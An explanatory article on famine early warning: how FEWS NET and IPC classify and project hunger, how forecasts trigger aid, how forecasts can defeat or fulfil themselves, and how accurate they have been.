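# Forecasts That Change Their Own Outcomes in Humanitarian Aid

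## How does a hunger forecast decide where aid goes?

Famine early warning means forecasting severe hunger months ahead, so that governments and aid agencies can send food, cash and medical care before people starve. Agencies rely most on forecasts from two bodies. The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is both a five-phase scale for acute hunger and the partnership that applies it. It began in Somalia in 2004, and 19 humanitarian organisations and regional bodies oversaw it by August 2025, according to The Irish Times (2025).

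A hunger forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts. If people believe a famine forecast and pay for food in time, the famine may not happen, and the forecast then looks wrong. How this happens depends on what forecasters predict and how a prediction leads to a delivery of food or cash.

### The scale

IPC analysts sort households and areas into five phases. The figures below come from the reference table in IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), which analysts use as a guide rather than a formula.

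| Phase | What households face | Acute malnutrition among children under five | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Enough food and other essentials, without unusual measures | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Just enough food, but some other essentials out of reach | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 |
| 3 Crisis | Gaps in food, or minimum needs met only by using up essential assets | 10–14.9%, or above usual | 0.5–0.99 |
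| 4 Emergency | Large gaps in food, or emergency measures to fill them | 15–29.9%, or far above usual | 1–1.99, or over twice the usual rate |
| 5 Famine | Extreme lack of food; starvation, destitution and death | 30% or more | 2 or more |

An area enters a phase when at least 20 percent of its people are in that phase or a worse one. If 9 percent of a district's people are in Phase 4, 14 percent are in Phase 3 and the rest are better off, the district is mapped as Phase 3, because 23 percent of its people are in Phase 3 or worse but only 9 percent are in Phase 4. The rule makes the map easy to read but hides large differences between areas. A district with 20 percent of its people in Phase 3 gets the same colour as one with 70 percent, yet one extra percentage point can move an area up a phase. Where the data allow, analysts also publish the number of people in each phase.

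In Phase 5, a household with an extreme lack of food is classified as in Catastrophe, while an area is classified as in Famine only when three conditions hold together: at least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from hunger combined with disease. In a district of 200,000 people, that last threshold means 40 deaths a day, not counting deaths from violence. Analysts with clear evidence on all three conditions classify Famine "with solid evidence". If they have clear evidence on two and good grounds for inferring the third, they classify it "with reasonable evidence". Many people will already have died before anyone declares a famine (IPC, 2024).

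### Who makes the forecast

FEWS NET and the IPC use different methods, but both publish assessments of an area's current phase and projections of its phase some months ahead.

In each country, a technical working group of officials, UN agencies and charities produces the IPC analysis. The government hosts the group where feasible. Members pool surveys, prices, crop reports and field observations, grade each piece of evidence for reliability, and debate until they agree on a phase, using their own judgment as well as the reference table. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44 percent of households had a "poor" food consumption score, which corresponds to Phase 4 or 5 in the table. The analysts noted that 13 percent scored "poor" even in a normal year, since people there traditionally live largely on cereals and vegetables, and that fewer than 10 percent of households had resorted to emergency measures.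 They settled on Phase 3. Researchers who later check a forecast against the "observed" phase are comparing it with a committee's judgment like this one.

FEWS NET's own analysts make its forecasts, using scenarios. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* lays out eight steps. Analysts choose the area and period, classify current hunger, and write down their assumptions about the future. They then work out how those assumptions would affect poor households' income and food, classify the households, and then classify the area. Last, they list events that could change the scenario. FEWS NET publishes full outlooks in February, June and October, each covering the next eight months with one map of current conditions and two of projected conditions. It publishes shorter updates in the other months. FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* describes the result as "IPC-compatible", meaning that FEWS NET uses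 the same scale and key protocols as the IPC but does not need its partners to agree, which helps when time is short or independence matters.

The IPC's schedule is less fixed, and a classification can hold for a few weeks or up to a year, depending on how stable conditions are. In Somalia, the IPC usually publishes two analyses a year, timed to the rainy seasons and covering about six months each, according to Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026) in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*. They compared the IPC and FEWS NET in Somalia from 2017 to 2025 and found that their assessments of current conditions agreed closely, but FEWS NET projected Emergency and Famine much more often than the IPC did.

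Both systems include the effects of aid in their classifications, which readers of the maps can easily miss. A current assessment records how hungry people are with the aid they already receive. A projection includes aid that agencies have planned and will probably fund and deliver, but not aid they have only requested. A family that would go hungry without its rations may therefore be in Phase 2, outside the published count of people in Phase 3 or worse. FEWS NET produces a second set of maps with an exclamation mark on areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid. The IPC manual warns analysts against using its classifications to measure what aid has achieved.

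A projection describes only the most likely future. If analysts also see a worse but credible future that would end in Famine, they issue a separate statement called a "risk of famine". This statement does not classify any area as Phase 5 or estimate how many people would be affected. FEWS NET (2025) looks for this risk in the last of its eight steps.

The Famine Review Committee must examine the case before FEWS NET or an IPC working group can classify an area as being in Famine, now or in a projection. Four to six independent specialists lead the committee, according to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024). They review the evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths and judge whether it supports the classification, usually within two to three weeks. A review begins when analysts conclude that at least one area has reached Famine or will reach it,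 or when they cannot agree. Governments and international agencies, not the committee, decide whether to declare a famine, and the committee's finding does not oblige anyone to send aid.

### From rain to rations in Somalia

Somalia has two rainy seasons, the gu from April to June and the deyr from October to December. In October 2025, FEWS NET's *Below-average deyr rains to drive Emergency amid humanitarian funding cuts* (2025) forecast that a poor deyr would lead to Emergency (Phase 4) conditions. By February the crops had failed. FEWS NET's *Somalia Food Security Outlook* (2026) projected widespread Phase 4 until May because of the failed crops, soaring food and water prices, and insecurity. When crops fail, families lose the food they would have grown and the wages they would have earned harvesting other people's crops, just as market prices rise.

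In April, FEWS NET's *Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform* (2026) gave a sharper warning, naming two southern farming and herding zones. The IPC reached a similar finding for Burhakaba, a district of around 200,000 people also in the south, as Citizen Digital's *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* reported. More than 37 percent of young children there were acutely malnourished, which was already past the famine threshold for malnutrition. The IPC nonetheless reported only a risk of Famine, under a worst case that combined failed rains, soaring food prices and less food aid than expected. The forecast therefore depended on aid as well as the weather. Prices were already rising, with diesel in Mogadishu up 65 percent between January and April, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO also cited an IPC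 estimate of about 6 million Somalis in Phase 3 or worse between April and June, 1.9 million of them in Phase 4.

The map reduces all of this to one colour per area, with a small bag symbol where food aid supplies a good part of what people eat. It then goes to donor governments, whose funding is discretionary, so the phases don't determine how much they give. Agencies divide what arrives, using the phases to help them choose between districts.

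Aid to Somalia fell despite a forecast risk of famine. On 23 September 2026, the country's food security analysis unit (FSNAU) announced in *A New Risk of Famine Arises* (2026) that there was a risk of famine for the second IPC analysis in a row, this time with El Niño floods among the causes. Six days later, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, said that from October it would reach fewer than 5 percent of Somalis in emergency hunger, according to Xinhua's *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia* (2026). WFP expected nearly 1.5 million people to be in emergency hunger by the end of the year, so it would reach fewer than 75,000 of them. It had helped more than four million people a month during the drought of 2022–2023.

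By 27 November the risk of famine in Somalia had receded, according to FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), although displaced people in the town of Baidoa were still in Phase 4. The map alone doesn't show whether the change was due to better rain, earlier aid or an overly pessimistic worst-case scenario.

### Money that a trigger releases

UNDRR (2025), the UN office for disaster risk, defines anticipatory action as acting ahead of a predicted hazard to prevent or reduce the harm before it fully unfolds. Donors and agencies agree on a plan and set money aside, then choose a trigger, the forecast value at which the money is released. Because they settle the funding in advance, they don't have to debate it when the forecast arrives.

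The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the largest contributor to such schemes. Its drought plan for Afghanistan can be triggered in February, if the seasonal forecast for March to May puts rainfall in any of three provinces below a level expected about once in 4.2 years, or in April, if a combined drought indicator passes a 1-in-5.2-year mark. The April condition was met in 2025, and CERF paid out $6.7 million to help about 200,000 people. The process can be very quick. Cuba received $4 million within four minutes as Hurricane Melissa approached.

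Some triggers use hunger projections directly. Seyffer and colleagues describe a Red Cross protocol for Somalia, approved in 2024, that starts early action only when a drought forecast and an index built from FEWS NET projections both pass their thresholds. The choice of forecaster affects how often a trigger releases money. HeiGIT's *New Paper*, which summarizes the institute's own comparison, notes that a trigger set at the Emergency level could have fired considerably more often between 2017 and 2025 with FEWS NET data than with IPC data.

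These schemes are still small. CERF had committed $124.7 million to them by November 2025, up from $48 million in 2020. It supplied about half of all such pre-arranged money in 2024. Its first scheme, set up in Somalia in 2019, is no longer active.

### Where AI enters, and where people still decide

Most of the AI in this chain is used near the beginning, to prepare data. Button (2026) writes in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* that FEWS NET was using machine learning and satellite imagery long before chatbots. Its engineers use AI to clean and standardise data from many sources, and its scientists use heavy computing to track weather and emerging shocks. FEWS NET also uses statistical models of markets and prices in its scenarios, and it wants better models. Its staff have begun using language models to search thousands of old reports for connections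 between the causes of hunger. They plan to use the results to build causal graphs and a database of past assumptions that would eventually guide analysts in the field.

Other models estimate hunger itself. Seyffer and colleagues cite two examples. A 2019 system by Lentz and colleagues predicts food crises in near real time from public data, which is most useful where nobody has run a recent survey. A 2024 model by Busker and colleagues predicts IPC phases up to 12 months ahead. Aid agencies still rely mainly on FEWS NET and the IPC.

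AI also helps release aid money, though its role is smaller than some descriptions suggest. In *Using AI to Fight World Hunger*, Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) credit it with automating triggers so that approved action can start at once. But the Afghan trigger compares a drought measure with a set threshold, which a spreadsheet could do. Nigeria's flood scheme, which paid out $7 million in 2025, is a clearer example of AI's role. It releases money when either a European flood model or Google's machine-learned forecast predicts that a river's flow will pass a threshold chosen by people.

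People also choose the assumptions in a scenario, decide what the indicators mean locally, and settle the phase. Button, who is FEWS NET's senior communications lead and so not a neutral source, defends that arrangement with an example. FEWS NET tried to count East African herds from satellite images and found no cattle, because the satellite passed at noon, when the animals were standing under trees. An earlier pass might have found them, so the example shows the need to know what satellite images can capture more than it shows a limit of machine learning.

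Her other examples are more convincing. A model trained on data about herders and drought in the Horn of Africa is of little use for predicting hunger among coffee farmers in Latin America, and no past data would have prepared a model for the jump in wheat and fertiliser prices after the invasion of Ukraine. Human analysts hadn't seen such a shock before either, but they could reason that lost exports would make bread more expensive. Language models can now do some of that reasoning, which is presumably part of their appeal to FEWS NET. Accountability would still be a reason to keep human analysts. Governments and local organisations share data with people they have come to trust, and a donor deciding who gets food first will want someone who can explain the reasons for the forecast's assumptions.

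In their November 2026 outlook, FAO and WFP list 16 hunger hotspots, up from 13 in June, and see a risk of famine in parts of Sudan and South Sudan. Funding for food and nutrition aid in the five worst hotspots fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, and an FAO official warned that the cuts are also undermining data collection on the crisis, according to a Reuters report by Schoenthaler (2026), *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*.

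## How can a forecast change the outcome it predicts?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton used an invented bank to explain how a prediction can change events. In his example, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof that they were right. Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on its orbit.

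In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating or self-negating prediction. It changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. Merton set this case aside, but it matters more for famine. The outcome is a poor guide to how much the forecaster knew, because a self-fulfilling forecast can make a false belief look right and a self-defeating one can make a sound belief look wrong.

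### Can a published forecast still come true?

Before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. A generation later, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished a public prediction from a private one, which changes nothing because nobody else hears it. They concluded that a public prediction could come true even though people react to it, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction.

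Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows its publication, both as percentages. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if it is 100, the outcome can't be higher. So if R has no jumps, at least one forecast from 0 to 100 must be correct.

Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of a district's people would be in Phase 4 or worse without aid, and that each percentage point in the published forecast brings enough aid to lower that share by half a point. Then R(ŷ) = 30 − ŷ/2. If the forecaster publishes 30 percent, which would have been correct if kept private, only 15 percent end up in Phase 4 or worse. If the forecaster publishes 20 percent, the forecast is correct because 20 percent end up there, but more people go hungry. An area is classified as Phase 4 (Emergency) when the share reaches 20 percent,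 so publishing the inaccurate forecast of 30 percent would keep the district out of Emergency.

Aid doesn't always increase gradually as the forecast rises, though, because a trigger releases its money all at once. Suppose donors pay only if the forecast is 25 percent or more, and their aid then cuts the share of people in Phase 4 or worse from 30 percent to 10 percent. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 25 percent leads to an outcome of 30 percent, and any forecast of 25 percent or more leads to an outcome of 10 percent.

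Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can overcome jumps like this if they can choose forecasts at random and only need to be right on average. In the trigger example, they could publish a number just under 25 three times out of four and 25 the rest of the time. The outcomes would then average 25 percent, matching the forecasts. But this would be a terrible way to run an aid programme, because chance would decide who received food. The forecasts would also be almost identical, even though the outcomes would vary between 10 and 30 percent. Perdomo also notes that predictions can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in them.

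Other economists doubted how widely the 1954 result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating predictions leave at least one correct prediction available, but even if he was right, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's commodity-market model must know every equation, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A famine forecaster would need to know how donors would respond to numbers that nobody has published. Perdomo's method learns this by trial, with each famine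 as a trial, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

### Outcome performativity

Computer scientists took up the subject in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which means prediction that changes the outcomes or data it is about. "Performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something rather than describing something. Hunger forecasting mostly involves a special case called outcome performativity, which *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) defined. In this case, a prediction affects the outcome of the case it concerns but not the facts known about that case.

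The function p*(x, ŷ) gives the chance of the outcome, where x is what the forecaster knows about the case and ŷ is the prediction. Changing ŷ makes no difference to where a comet goes, but in a district short of food, a warning may lower the chance of an emergency even though the failed rains and last year's harvest, which are part of x, stay the same.

Kim and Perdomo give the example of early warning systems that American schools use to find pupils at risk of dropping out. If a system correctly flags a pupil and extra help then enables that pupil to graduate, the warning looks mistaken. The two researchers describe a tension between forecasting, which aims to match the outcome, and steering, which aims to improve it. A forecasting score penalises the gap between prediction and outcome, while a pure steering score depends only on how good the outcome is. In the district with the smooth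 response, a forecast of 20 percent gets the best forecasting score and a forecast of 30 percent gets the best steering score.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes the same situation as two causal paths. Applied to hunger, the first path is that failed rains lead to lost harvests, which cause hunger. The second is that failed rains lead to an alarming forecast, which brings aid and reduces hunger. The paper studies what outcome to expect for a given case if someone *set* the prediction to a chosen value. This is different from comparing districts that happened to receive different forecasts. Districts with alarming forecasts are usually worse off to begin with, so comparing them with other districts could make it look as though warnings cause hunger.

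This model leaves out any effect that a forecast for one district has on another. It also treats the known facts as fixed. This is reasonable for a single forecast but less so over several seasons, because a family that sells its goats this year won't have them in the next drought.

Outcome performativity differs from ordinary drift, in which the world changes for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates changes that come from outside a model from changes that its own use causes. War is an outside change. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an unusual rise in conflict events raises the chance that an area will be in Phase 3 or worse three months later by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on which conflict records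 were used. That effect would occur even if the forecast were never released. A change is performative only if withholding the forecast would have altered it. Both kinds of change can make a model less accurate, and repeated retraining (covered later) treats them alike.

Gaming is a different effect, in which people alter the information a model receives to get the result they want. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a hospital patient exaggerates symptoms to get more follow-up care. A village leader could similarly tell surveyors that families are eating less than they are. The usual theory of gaming assumes that people change the inputs but not the link between inputs and outcomes. In outcome performativity, the forecast changes the outcome even though the inputs stay the same, and this can happen without anyone cheating. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting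 Performative Prediction*, give the example of drivers who all follow a navigation app onto the same clear road and block it.

In practice, a false warning can be hard to tell apart from one that brought aid in time to prevent a crisis. If a leader invents a shortage and aid arrives and no crisis follows, the result looks the same as if aid had averted a real crisis.

### Who responds to a hunger forecast

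A forecast can change hunger only through people who act on it, and most of them could push the outcome either way.

| Who responds | Could reduce hunger by | Could increase hunger by |
|---|---|---|
| Donors and aid agencies | Sending food, cash or medical care sooner | Moving aid away from districts that have no warning |
| Governments | Releasing grain reserves, easing imports, letting agencies in | Denying the crisis or obstructing aid |
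| Traders | Importing food before prices peak | Hoarding stocks to sell at a higher price later |
| Families | Selling a few animals while they still fetch a good price, or moving to where there is food or work | Selling all at once, which drives down livestock prices, or crowding into camps where disease spreads |

The best evidence concerns aid and comes from Chungmann Kim's *Hearing the Alarm* (2026), which covers Afghanistan's 34 regions from 2017 to 2022. The IPC raised its hunger classification for 19 of them from Phase 3 to Phase 4 at some point, and Kim compared how aid changed there after this alert with how it changed elsewhere. Aid rose quickly but faded after the first few months, and it fell well short of basic needs. Fighting, food price inflation and severe drought produced no similar immediate rise, which suggests donors were reacting to the alert itself and not just to bad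 conditions.

Kim's evidence is limited in two ways. Only 22 percent of the 3,017 aid records named a region, so Kim couldn't trace most of them. The alerts were also changes in a region's IPC phase, not forecasts made months ahead, and donors may well respond less to a crisis that hasn't started.

More aid should reduce hunger, but it is hard to measure by how much. In *Assessing the Causal Impact of Humanitarian Aid on Food Security*, Cerdà-Bautista, Tárraga and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of cash aid on malnutrition at country level in the Horn of Africa. They attributed this to a small sample, poor data and an incomplete understanding of what causes malnutrition, so the result is weak evidence about whether cash works.

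The evidence on governments mostly concerns inaction and obstruction. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that large-scale early action depends on a political decision to release money, and that foreign policy and domestic concerns usually outweigh need in that decision. In Somalia in 2011, donors' efforts to keep aid out of the hands of the Islamist group al-Shabaab delayed the response. Machefer and colleagues likewise attribute the famines of the past fifteen years in Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza to political decisions, including the obstruction of aid. None of this shows that a forecast provoked obstruction. A government that blocks aid usually stops a forecast from defeating itself, but that doesn't make the forecast self-fulfilling, even though people starve and the forecast looks accurate.

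There is a good theory of how traders might respond to a forecast, but much less evidence. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Grain traders who ship food to a market because they expect others to leave it short are acting as hermits, and they help prevent the forecast shortage. Traders who hold back grain because they expect everyone else to do so are trackers, and they can create the shortage they fear. A hunger forecast could lead to either response, and the theory doesn't show which is more common.

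A forecast that moved food prices would matter, because prices affect hunger. Machefer and colleagues estimated that a local spike in food prices raises the chance of a crisis three months later by about 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8. This estimate does not show whether forecasts move prices.

Families probably depend least on published forecasts, since they can see their own fields and animals. Much of their selling and moving would happen without a forecast. When a forecast does lead people to leave the flagged district, the share of hungry people there may fall because those who left are now hungry somewhere else. This can mislead anyone who later checks whether the forecast was right.

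### One hundred districts

Statisticians describe the effect of an action by comparing potential outcomes. The effect of aid on a district is the difference between its outcome if aid comes and its outcome if aid doesn't. Only one of these outcomes can ever be observed.

Suppose forecasters predict that 100 districts will reach Emergency unless they get aid, and all 100 get it. Without aid, 60 would have reached Emergency. The aid keeps 40 of those 60 out of Emergency, so 20 still reach it.

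| Number of districts | Outcome without aid | Outcome with aid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Emergency | Emergency |
| 40 | Emergency | No Emergency |
| 40 | No Emergency | No Emergency |

Observers see only the right-hand column, so they count 20 emergencies and conclude that the forecasters were right 20 percent of the time. The warning was actually right 60 percent of the time. Half of the 80 districts that look like false alarms are averted crises, but a district's final phase doesn't show whether it is one of them.

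The more emergencies the aid prevents, the less accurate the forecasts appear. If the aid had prevented 55 emergencies instead of 40, the forecasters would seem to have been right only 5 percent of the time. Their apparent accuracy would have been highest, at 60 percent, if no aid had come.

A quiet district doesn't necessarily show that the aid worked, either. There would also be 20 observed emergencies if only 20 districts had ever been in danger and the aid had prevented nothing. If aid never causes an emergency, the warning's true accuracy could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. A forecaster who says "it would have been much worse" may be right, but a poor forecaster could say the same, so narrowing that range requires another way to estimate what would have happened without aid.

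### The effect of the warning and the effect of the aid

In this example the aid averted 40 emergencies, but the warning may have averted fewer. Some of the aid would probably have arrived anyway, through programmes already running or because of news coverage or a donor's political interests. In the Ethiopian famine of 1983–85, news coverage rather than a forecast prompted large-scale aid, though far too late. The aid arrived only after television showed people starving, according to Government Executive (2013), and Ethiopia's government was then slow to distribute it. Between 400,000 and 1 million people died.

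So a third situation needs adding, in which nobody issues a warning but donors respond as they otherwise would. Suppose the aid that came in that case would have prevented 30 of the 60 emergencies:

- With no aid, there are 60 emergencies.
- With no warning but the usual aid, there are 30.
- With the warning and the aid that follows, there are 20.

The aid averts 40 emergencies, but the warning averts only 10. In Kim and Perdomo's notation, the warning lowers the average chance of an emergency in these districts from 0.30 to 0.20. Those 10 districts may not have received more aid in total, since the same food arriving two months earlier could have averted their emergencies.

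Chungmann Kim's study is useful here, even though it didn't measure hunger, because it estimates how much aid an alert adds. A forecaster can fairly take credit only for what that extra aid achieves, plus or minus the effects of what traders, governments and families do in response to the same warning. The forecast's effect is closest to the aid's full effect where a pre-agreed trigger releases the money, since that payment wouldn't happen without the forecast. But Machefer and colleagues report that funding for such schemes made up only 1 percent of international humanitarian aid in 2025.

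The distinction also means that a self-defeating forecast need not look very wrong, since projections already count planned aid that will probably arrive. Forecasters who correctly allowed for all the aid that would have come anyway would expect 30 emergencies in these 100 districts, not 60. If 20 occurred, they would be off by 10, the number averted because of their warning.

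## How accurate have famine forecasts been?

Researchers usually check a hunger forecast by comparing the phase it gave for an area with the phase analysts later recorded there. Both phases nearly always come from the same organisation, such as FEWS NET or the IPC. A forecast therefore counts as correct when the organisation's analysts later agree with it, even if they misjudged the area both times.

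Quantitative work began with Ethiopia, where Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, found FEWS NET's projections from January 2011 to June 2017 highly accurate overall. The projections were less accurate in the northeast, which is generally short of food, and during the 2015–16 El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall far away. Accuracy was also mixed when districts were moving into crisis, when warnings are most useful.

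The same two researchers and Peter Kareiva extended the work to six countries in the Horn of Africa in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (2020). Krishnamurthy Reddiar's doctoral dissertation, *Food Security Tipping Points* (2020), sets out the method and results. Backer and Billing's *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (2021) and Bertetti and colleagues' *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (2024) each covered 24 African countries and Yemen. Seyffer and colleagues, whose Somalia comparison is discussed earlier, were the first to score FEWS NET and IPC projections side by side.

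| Evaluation | Forecasts checked | Share that matched the later assessment | Treatment of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy Reddiar | FEWS NET, Horn of Africa, 2011–2019 | South Sudan 80%, Ethiopia and Somalia 85%, Sudan 90%, Kenya 92%, Uganda 95% | Added back the estimated effect of aid |
| Backer and Billing | FEWS NET, 25 countries, 2009–2020 | 84% | Examined whether accuracy varied with aid |
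| Bertetti and colleagues | FEWS NET, 25 countries, from 2016 | 78% | No adjustment |
| Seyffer and colleagues | FEWS NET, Somalia, 2017–2025 | 61.8% | No adjustment |
| Seyffer and colleagues | IPC, Somalia, 2017–2025 | 64.5% | No adjustment |

Most forecast errors were small. Only 1.3 percent of the errors Bertetti and colleagues found were of two phases or more. In Somalia, the figure was 6.7 percent for FEWS NET and 3.1 percent for the IPC. But a one-phase error can still matter a great deal if a trigger releases money at Phase 4 and not at Phase 3.

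### What does the 84 percent measure?

Backer and Billing give 84 percent as FEWS NET's overall accuracy, and add that accuracy drops sharply as hunger gets worse. *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024) instead describes the figure as FEWS NET's accuracy in identifying potential crises, meaning Phase 3 or above. If accuracy averages 84 percent over all phases and falls with severity, the rate for crises alone must be lower.

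How researchers divide the map also matters. Backer and Billing (2021) explain in a companion article, *Visualizing trends in food security across Africa, 2009–2020*, that they converted FEWS NET's maps into grid squares half a degree on each side, or roughly 55 kilometres near the equator. This allows places to be compared over time even when FEWS NET redraws its zones. Bertetti and colleagues object that it also turns a large zone where everyone lives off the same crop into many data points. They instead used FEWS NET's own combinations of districts and livelihood zones (areas where people get their food and income in similar ways), but their method gives a nearly empty area as much weight as a crowded one.

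Places that rarely have food shortages raise overall accuracy scores. Bertetti and colleagues found FEWS NET about 92 percent accurate in Uganda, but they note that a forecast of Phase 1 will usually be right there because the country has enough food most of the time. Of the countries they covered, accuracy was lowest in Somalia, at 57 percent, and South Sudan, at 60 percent.

Howe and colleagues report that Backer and Billing's accuracy figure falls to 29 percent for famine (Phase 5). Taken literally, that is the share of Phase 5 forecasts that were followed by a recorded famine. Howe and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may have prompted action that, even if late, kept the situation from becoming a famine. It's plausible that the forecasts were self-defeating in this way, but Howe and colleagues don't test it. Famine forecasts are also rare, and one large crisis can fill many neighbouring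 grid squares, so a single averted famine or bad forecast could change the percentage a lot.

### The rule that nothing changes

Bertetti and colleagues also compared FEWS NET's forecasts with three simple rules that require no forecasting skill, using the same areas and periods. FEWS NET's forecasts were right 78 percent of the time. Repeating the last recorded phase was right 76 percent of the time, taking the worse of the last two phases 74 percent, and copying the phase from the same season a year earlier 67 percent.

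Hunger usually changes slowly from one report to the next, so repeating the last phase gets only 24 of every 100 classifications wrong. FEWS NET, at 78 percent accuracy, gets 22 wrong, which means the analysts' work removes about one error in twelve. Seyffer and colleagues note that the 2024 machine-learned model by Busker and colleagues performs about as well as FEWS NET in herding areas. But a model could match FEWS NET on overall accuracy and still be barely better than repeating the last phase.

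However, the test is slightly unfair to FEWS NET. In the February outlook, the near-term map runs to May and the medium-term map covers June to September. Bertetti and colleagues scored the near-term map against the next report's assessment, which describes June, a month the map doesn't cover. Backer and Billing scored the medium-term map, which does cover June. This may explain part of the gap between 78 and 84 percent, although the two studies also used different years and units.

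A bigger limitation of the rule is that it always predicts no change, so it misses every deterioration. Krishnamurthy Reddiar counted 3,014 cases in the Horn of Africa in which an area worsened to Phase 3 or beyond. FEWS NET had forecast 1,949 of them, or 65 percent. That figure is probably the best single piece of evidence that the forecasts contain useful information, although it leaves out deteriorations that FEWS NET forecast but that did not happen.

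FEWS NET caught a larger share of these deteriorations where they happened often. In northern South Sudan, which had the most, it missed fewer than 20 percent. Parts of northern Somalia had only one, and FEWS NET missed it. Krishnamurthy Reddiar suggests that analysts learn the causes of crises in places that keep having them and pay less attention elsewhere.

Aid can also make the rule look more accurate than the forecaster. Suppose 100 districts are in Phase 3, and a forecaster warns that 10 of them will rise to Phase 4. All 10 would have risen without extra aid, but the warning brings aid that keeps six of them in Phase 3. The forecaster then scores 94 out of 100, because those six warnings are counted as wrong. The rule, which always predicts no change, scores 96 because only four districts changed. FEWS NET's lead of two percentage points may therefore understate its analysts' skill,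 but nobody has measured by how much.

### Why do the scores for Somalia differ so much?

Bertetti and colleagues put FEWS NET's accuracy in Somalia at 57 percent, Seyffer and colleagues at 61.8 percent, and Krishnamurthy Reddiar at 85 percent. The periods they studied partly overlap.

Some of the difference comes from ordinary choices of method. Krishnamurthy Reddiar scored forecasts for Somalia in 19 large livelihood zones and weighted them by population, while the other researchers used smaller areas and ignored population. The years studied also matter. In late 2019, after a long drought, far more rain fell than forecasters expected, causing flash floods and driving people from their homes. Bertetti and colleagues found that accuracy in Somalia was then among the lowest they recorded anywhere.

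Krishnamurthy Reddiar also adjusted the outcomes to account for aid. For areas marked with an exclamation mark, FEWS NET also estimates how many phases worse hunger would be without aid. Krishnamurthy Reddiar added that number to the area's phase, so a Phase 2 area with an estimated effect of one phase counted as Phase 3. No other study in the table makes this correction.

After the correction, 63 percent of the errors across the Horn were underestimates and 37 percent overestimates. Studies without the correction found more overestimates than underestimates. Seyffer and colleagues found that FEWS NET overestimated hunger in 26.6 percent of cases and underestimated it in 11.6 percent, while the IPC overestimated it in 22.0 percent and underestimated it in 13.6 percent. Backer and Billing also found that errors tended to be overestimates.

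Aid may not explain the overestimates, even though they stop being the majority once its effect is added back in. The studies cover different places and years, and even after the correction, Krishnamurthy Reddiar found Somalia, South Sudan and parts of Sudan especially prone to overestimates. The correction also depends on FEWS NET's own opinion of what would have happened without aid.

Correcting the recorded outcome for the effect of aid without also correcting the forecast creates errors, because the forecast already allows for expected aid. Suppose forecasters expect rations to keep a district in Phase 2, and the rations arrive and do so. If a researcher then raises the outcome to Phase 3, to estimate what would have happened without the rations, but leaves the forecast at Phase 2, a correct forecast is counted as an underestimate.

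The FEWS NET and IPC scores for Somalia are also not directly comparable, because the two publish on different schedules. Seyffer and colleagues paired each FEWS NET projection with an assessment of the first month it covered, which gave them 24 pairs of maps. IPC assessments rarely fall inside the period of an IPC projection, so for the IPC they used the month after the projection ended, which gave 12 pairs. They would therefore check a FEWS NET projection for February to May against an assessment for February, but an IPC projection for the same months against an assessment for June. If good rains arrived in between, the IPC projection could have been right for the months it covered and still look too pessimistic.

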